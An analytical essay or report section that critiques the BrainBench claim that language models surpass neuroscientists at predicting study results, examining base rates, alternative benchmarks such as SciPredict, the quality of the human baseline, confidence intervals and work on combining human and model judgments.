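A prediction of this kind is useful only to the extent that it improves on the base rate. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes attempts to predict A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the outcomes. The first system got its headline accuracy by exploiting how often each outcome occurred in the collection, and two later versions did no better than chance after a correction for this. BrainBench is partly protected from this problem because every pair contains one real and one altered abstract. But a simple rule such as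 "prefer the more common direction of effect" might still score above 50%, and the BrainBench paper reports no score for such a rule to compare with the models' scores.

Love's remark also implies that the models fail whenever the true finding is the more surprising of the two, because they always choose the less surprising text. The 2025 perplexity paper proposes that high perplexity may be an early sign of ideas with transformative potential. If so, the models would tend to miss the results that scientists would most like to foresee. Luo and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that a result predicted with high confidence "might be viewed as an incremental advance". They do not break down the scores by how surprising each finding was to experts, which would be the obvious way to check. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026)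 leaves open whether models can anticipate precise, novel ideas.

The appeal to patterns does not answer the objections about hints and editing, because habits in how neuroscientists write abstracts are also patterns a model can learn. Those habits don't help someone decide whether to run an experiment, since there is no abstract to read at that stage.

### Tests that leave the result out

Several later studies describe an experiment to models without giving them a finished text. SciPredict, a test by Scale AI and academic collaborators, uses only studies published after 31 March 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Specialists extracted the set-up and measurements from each paper, and the 15 models could not search the web.

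The models' scores of 14% to 26% on SciPredict aren't directly comparable with the 81% on BrainBench, because guessing produces a much lower score on SciPredict. Of its questions, 40% are multiple-choice with three or four options, 32% require a written answer that meets an expert's criteria, and 28% require a number within a set range. If each multiple-choice question had one right option, guessing on those and failing everything else would give about 10% to 13% overall, and the weakest models scored only slightly higher.

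When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and asked for written predictions of the same experiments, accuracy fell across nearly all model families. They warn that multiple-choice scores can overestimate how well a model would do in real research, where nobody supplies a list of possible results. The warning applies at least as strongly to a test with two options, such as BrainBench.

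SciPredict also offers indirect evidence about hints. For each question, specialists who had read the paper wrote notes on relevant background, mostly from earlier studies that it cited. The notes raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. The models had already learned more than 70% of the facts in the specialists' notes, yet nearly all the models did worse when the researchers removed those facts. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a fact helps a model apply it. Alternatively, the choice of facts may itself hint at the answer, because the specialist who chose them knew it. The effect is small, but abstracts could help models in the same way.

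The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they rated as highly predictable without an experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they rated as impossible to predict. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Sehwag and colleagues' public leaderboard with 25.3%. The leaderboard listed no models newer than late 2025, so its scores don't indicate what the models of December 2026 can do.

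Results from other fields are more encouraging. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature*, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. The researchers had the model simulate how Americans would respond to the materials in 70 survey experiments, then estimated the effects from those answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not yet public at the training cutoff, but exaggerated their size. The model was given experimental materials, so it had no altered abstract to detect.

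The most direct recent test is in machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to programs for eight data-science competitions. Five models predicted the score of each changed program from the existing program, its score and the proposed change. The actual score came from running the changed program, so the models had no write-up that could contain hints, and nobody had to create a false version by editing a real one.

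Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. GPT-6 Astra managed 76%, and the weakest model 69%. The 82% is similar to a BrainBench score, but Bansal and colleagues also measured how well the predictions matched the size of each change. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half of the variation ($R^2 = 0.49$), and it typically predicted large changes to be about 60% of their real size. A model can therefore predict the direction of most results correctly and still be mediocre at predicting which experiments will make a big difference.

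The competitions were public and well known, and machine learning experiments are less noisy than animal or human studies, so the 82% may not hold in neuroscience. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test in neuroscience, with predictions recorded before the data came in.

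## Does "surpass human experts" overstate the result?

The study's title compares models with human experts. The models' score of 81.4% is impressive largely because the neuroscientists scored only 63.4%, so the claim that models surpass experts depends on who those neuroscientists were, what they had to do and how precisely the study measured the gap.

### Who the experts were

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded 31 who failed a catch trial (an item meant to expose inattention), never moved the sliders for confidence and expertise, or admitted to cheating, such as by looking things up. The remaining 171 were 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or other academic staff, 18 predoctoral students, 12 research scientists and 4 others. They averaged 10.1 years of experience in neuroscience. It is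 reasonable to call them experts, though 40% were still students.

Specialty is a bigger problem than seniority. Each person judged nine pairs of abstracts, six altered by experts and three by GPT-4. The software chose pairs at random from those that the fewest people had seen, regardless of anyone's field, so a specialist in epilepsy could easily get an abstract on decision-making. Participants also rated their expertise on each item from 1 to 100. In the supplement, Luo and colleagues show that the top fifth of ratings starts at around 50, so roughly four in five answers came from people who rated themselves in the lower half of the scale.

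Answers in that top fifth were 66.2% accurate. With only about 200 answers, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the improvement on 63.4% could be chance. The figure suggests that better-matched experts would still score lower than the models. But someone who gives a rating of 50 or 60 is not necessarily a specialist, and BrainBench has no score for neuroscientists who work on the exact topic of the abstract.

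The study's exclusion rules removed at most 15 answers on the expert-altered pairs. They dropped any trial in which the participant recognised the abstract, which could have excluded exactly those specialists, and any answer that took less than five seconds. Each of the 171 participants judged six of these pairs, which makes 1,026 answers, and the analysis includes 1,011. If all 15 missing answers had been correct, the human average would have risen only to 63.9%.

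Some of the volunteers may also not have tried very hard. They were unpaid, and five seconds is a low minimum time for reading two abstracts. But if attentive experts were as accurate as the models and everyone else guessed, about 57% of the answers would have to be guesses, which is hard to believe of people who had passed both catch trials.

The 63.4% is also the average accuracy of individuals working alone. Each person judged six pairs, which is too few to identify the best experts. If all 171 experts had the same true accuracy, about 11 would get six out of six by luck. A panel would probably do better than an individual. The majority vote of five people would be right about 74% of the time if they erred independently and all pairs were equally hard. The real figure is probably lower, because some pairs mislead most people.

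Other researchers have since used a stronger baseline. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, they paid 24 people with directly relevant research experience to study the field for 4 to 16 hours, then used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A reading period like this is only possible when the test uses unpublished results. BrainBench could not have included one, because anyone who searched the literature might have found the published abstract.

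Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that claims of "super-human" performance often rest on human baselines that are neither rigorous nor well documented. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for the experts' field, their qualifications or experience, and how they were recruited. Luo and colleagues document these details for BrainBench, but their paper's title leaves them out.

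### Did the people and the models do the same task?

Participants saw the two versions with the differing passages in blue and green, and clicked on a colour to choose. The colours showed them exactly where the abstracts differed, so they could concentrate on those words. The models received one abstract at a time, without this help.

In other ways, the scoring favoured the models. A neuroscientist had to turn a vague impression into a decision, and tiredness or distraction can easily erase a faint preference. The models' answers were taken directly from perplexity, so even the smallest difference counted as correct if the original abstract had the lower value.

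*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people and AI systems with the same instructions, response format and tools. BrainBench used different response formats for people and models. In their later paper on reversed text, Luo, Ramscar and Love acknowledge that comparing people with language models is difficult, because models are often tested without preparation while people receive instructions and training. People's advantage from this was small in BrainBench, since they had one practice item and learned their results only at the end.

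The chat-tuned models are the closest to what most scientists use, and they scored about 2 to 4 points lower than the base models ($t(5) = 5.38$, $d = 0.77$). Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model to converse hinders its scientific inference. The study scored even these models by their perplexity on each abstract, so it did not measure how often a chatbot would be right if a neuroscientist asked it which abstract was real.

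These differences do not make the comparison unfair overall. The colours helped the people, the perplexity scoring helped the models, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The result is best understood as a comparison between neuroscientists' on-the-spot answers and what a researcher could extract from a model's probabilities.

### How certain is the gap?

For the gap between the models and the human experts, Luo and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 20 points, with $t(14) = 25.8$ and a Cohen's $d$ of 9.27. The $t$ value is the gap divided by its standard error, and $d$ is the gap divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.8 large, so 9.27 looks extremely large.

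The effect size is so large because it is calculated from the spread among the 15 models, whose scores were close together. The test treats the models as the sample and the human average as an exact number. The effect size for the GPT-4 pairs, 3.36, matches a formula in which the human variance is zero. The test also does not account for the somewhat different scores that models and humans would have had on a different set of 200 pairs.

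Nor do the 15 models amount to 15 independent pieces of evidence. Six of them are chat or instruction-tuned versions of others in the set. The correlations between models in which pairs they find hard average 0.75 and run from 0.59 up to 0.97, for Falcon-40B and its instruction-tuned version. A standard formula converts $n$ correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{15}{1 + 14 \times 0.75} \approx 1.3$$

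The models' perplexity gaps correlate at 0.75, but the correlation in which items they get right is probably lower. Even at 0.5, the 15 models would count as fewer than two independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even across companies. Running ten more models through BrainBench would therefore add little certainty about the gap.

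It is more useful to ask how much the gap would change with new pairs and new answers from people. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, and gives formulas for the resulting error. The following is a rough estimate based on those formulas, and Luo and colleagues report nothing like it. It cautiously counts the 15 models as one:

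$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.814 \times 0.186}{200} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{1011}} \approx 0.031$$

The gap is then 18 points with a standard error of about 3, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 24 points. This interval is about four times as wide as the published one but still well above zero.

This estimate treats the 1,011 human answers as independent, but they are not, because each pair received about five answers and each person gave about six. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error. If the human part of the error tripled here, the total error would be about 5.3 points. The gap would still be more than three times that, so the models' lead over these neuroscientists on these expert-altered pairs is solid.

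The lead on GPT-4's pairs is less secure. It rests on only 100 pairs and 503 human answers, and the published interval is 8 to 13 points. The same method gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, which widens the interval to roughly 2 to 19 points. The models probably beat the neuroscientists on these pairs too, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The apparent drop in the lead from 18 points to about 10 could also be chance.

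### How far the result extends

A standard error of 3 points applies only to similar pairs made from the same journal and judged by similar people. It doesn't show how models would compare with better-matched experts, or with experts on a task with more than two options. On SciPredict, for example, experts and models performed about equally well.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They present the two-option choice as only a first step, expect people to supply the scientific explanations, and write that prediction is "very important, but not everything". They also state that they preregistered none of their studies. Yet in the same passage on explanations, they write that language models "appear poised to supplant humans at prediction", which a lead on a two-option test is not enough to support.

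People and models agreed only weakly about which pairs were hard, with an average correlation of 0.15 on the pairs altered by experts and 0.27 on those altered by GPT-4. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, because each pair's difficulty for people was estimated from about five answers, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If true human accuracy varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percentage points, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. That is still low, which supports the authors' hope for teams of people and models.

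### Combining people and models

Yáñez, Luo and two colleagues, all from the BrainBench researchers' circle, tested this directly in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (*Patterns*, November 2025; preprint August 2024). They used the 503 human answers on GPT-4's 100 pairs, along with three chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They chose GPT-4's pairs because the gap between people and models was smaller there, and a far better partner can leave the other with nothing to add.

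The method is a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of one of two outcomes. For one person and one model,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_I + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the first abstract is the original. The term $x_H$ is the human's confidence, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second. The term $x_M$ is the model's confidence, measured by its perplexity gap and signed the same way. The weights $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ reflect how much to trust each one, and $\beta_I$ is a constant. Yáñez and colleagues fitted the weights on 99 pairs, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until every pair had served as the test pair.

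One person and three models can form 15 combinations, including each alone. Adding the person improved every team of models ($t = 8.24$, $p < 0.0001$). A person and a model together also did better than two models ($t = 10.39$, $p < 0.01$), although the person was the weaker partner. The significance figures share a common weakness, which is that the teams are not independent because they use the same three models and the same human answers. Still, the pattern is consistent and would be expected if the neuroscientists knew things that the models did not.

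Adding a person no longer reliably helped when the researchers ignored how confident each team member was in their choice. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, a news item from Yáñez's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, includes this condition in its text but not in its headline.

The person in each team was whichever of the 171 neuroscientists had judged that pair, so the gain did not depend on finding an exceptional expert. But the three models were not the best on BrainBench, and Yáñez and colleagues report no team results for the expert-altered pairs, where the models' lead over people was larger. Yáñez and colleagues also expect adding a person to help less as models improve.
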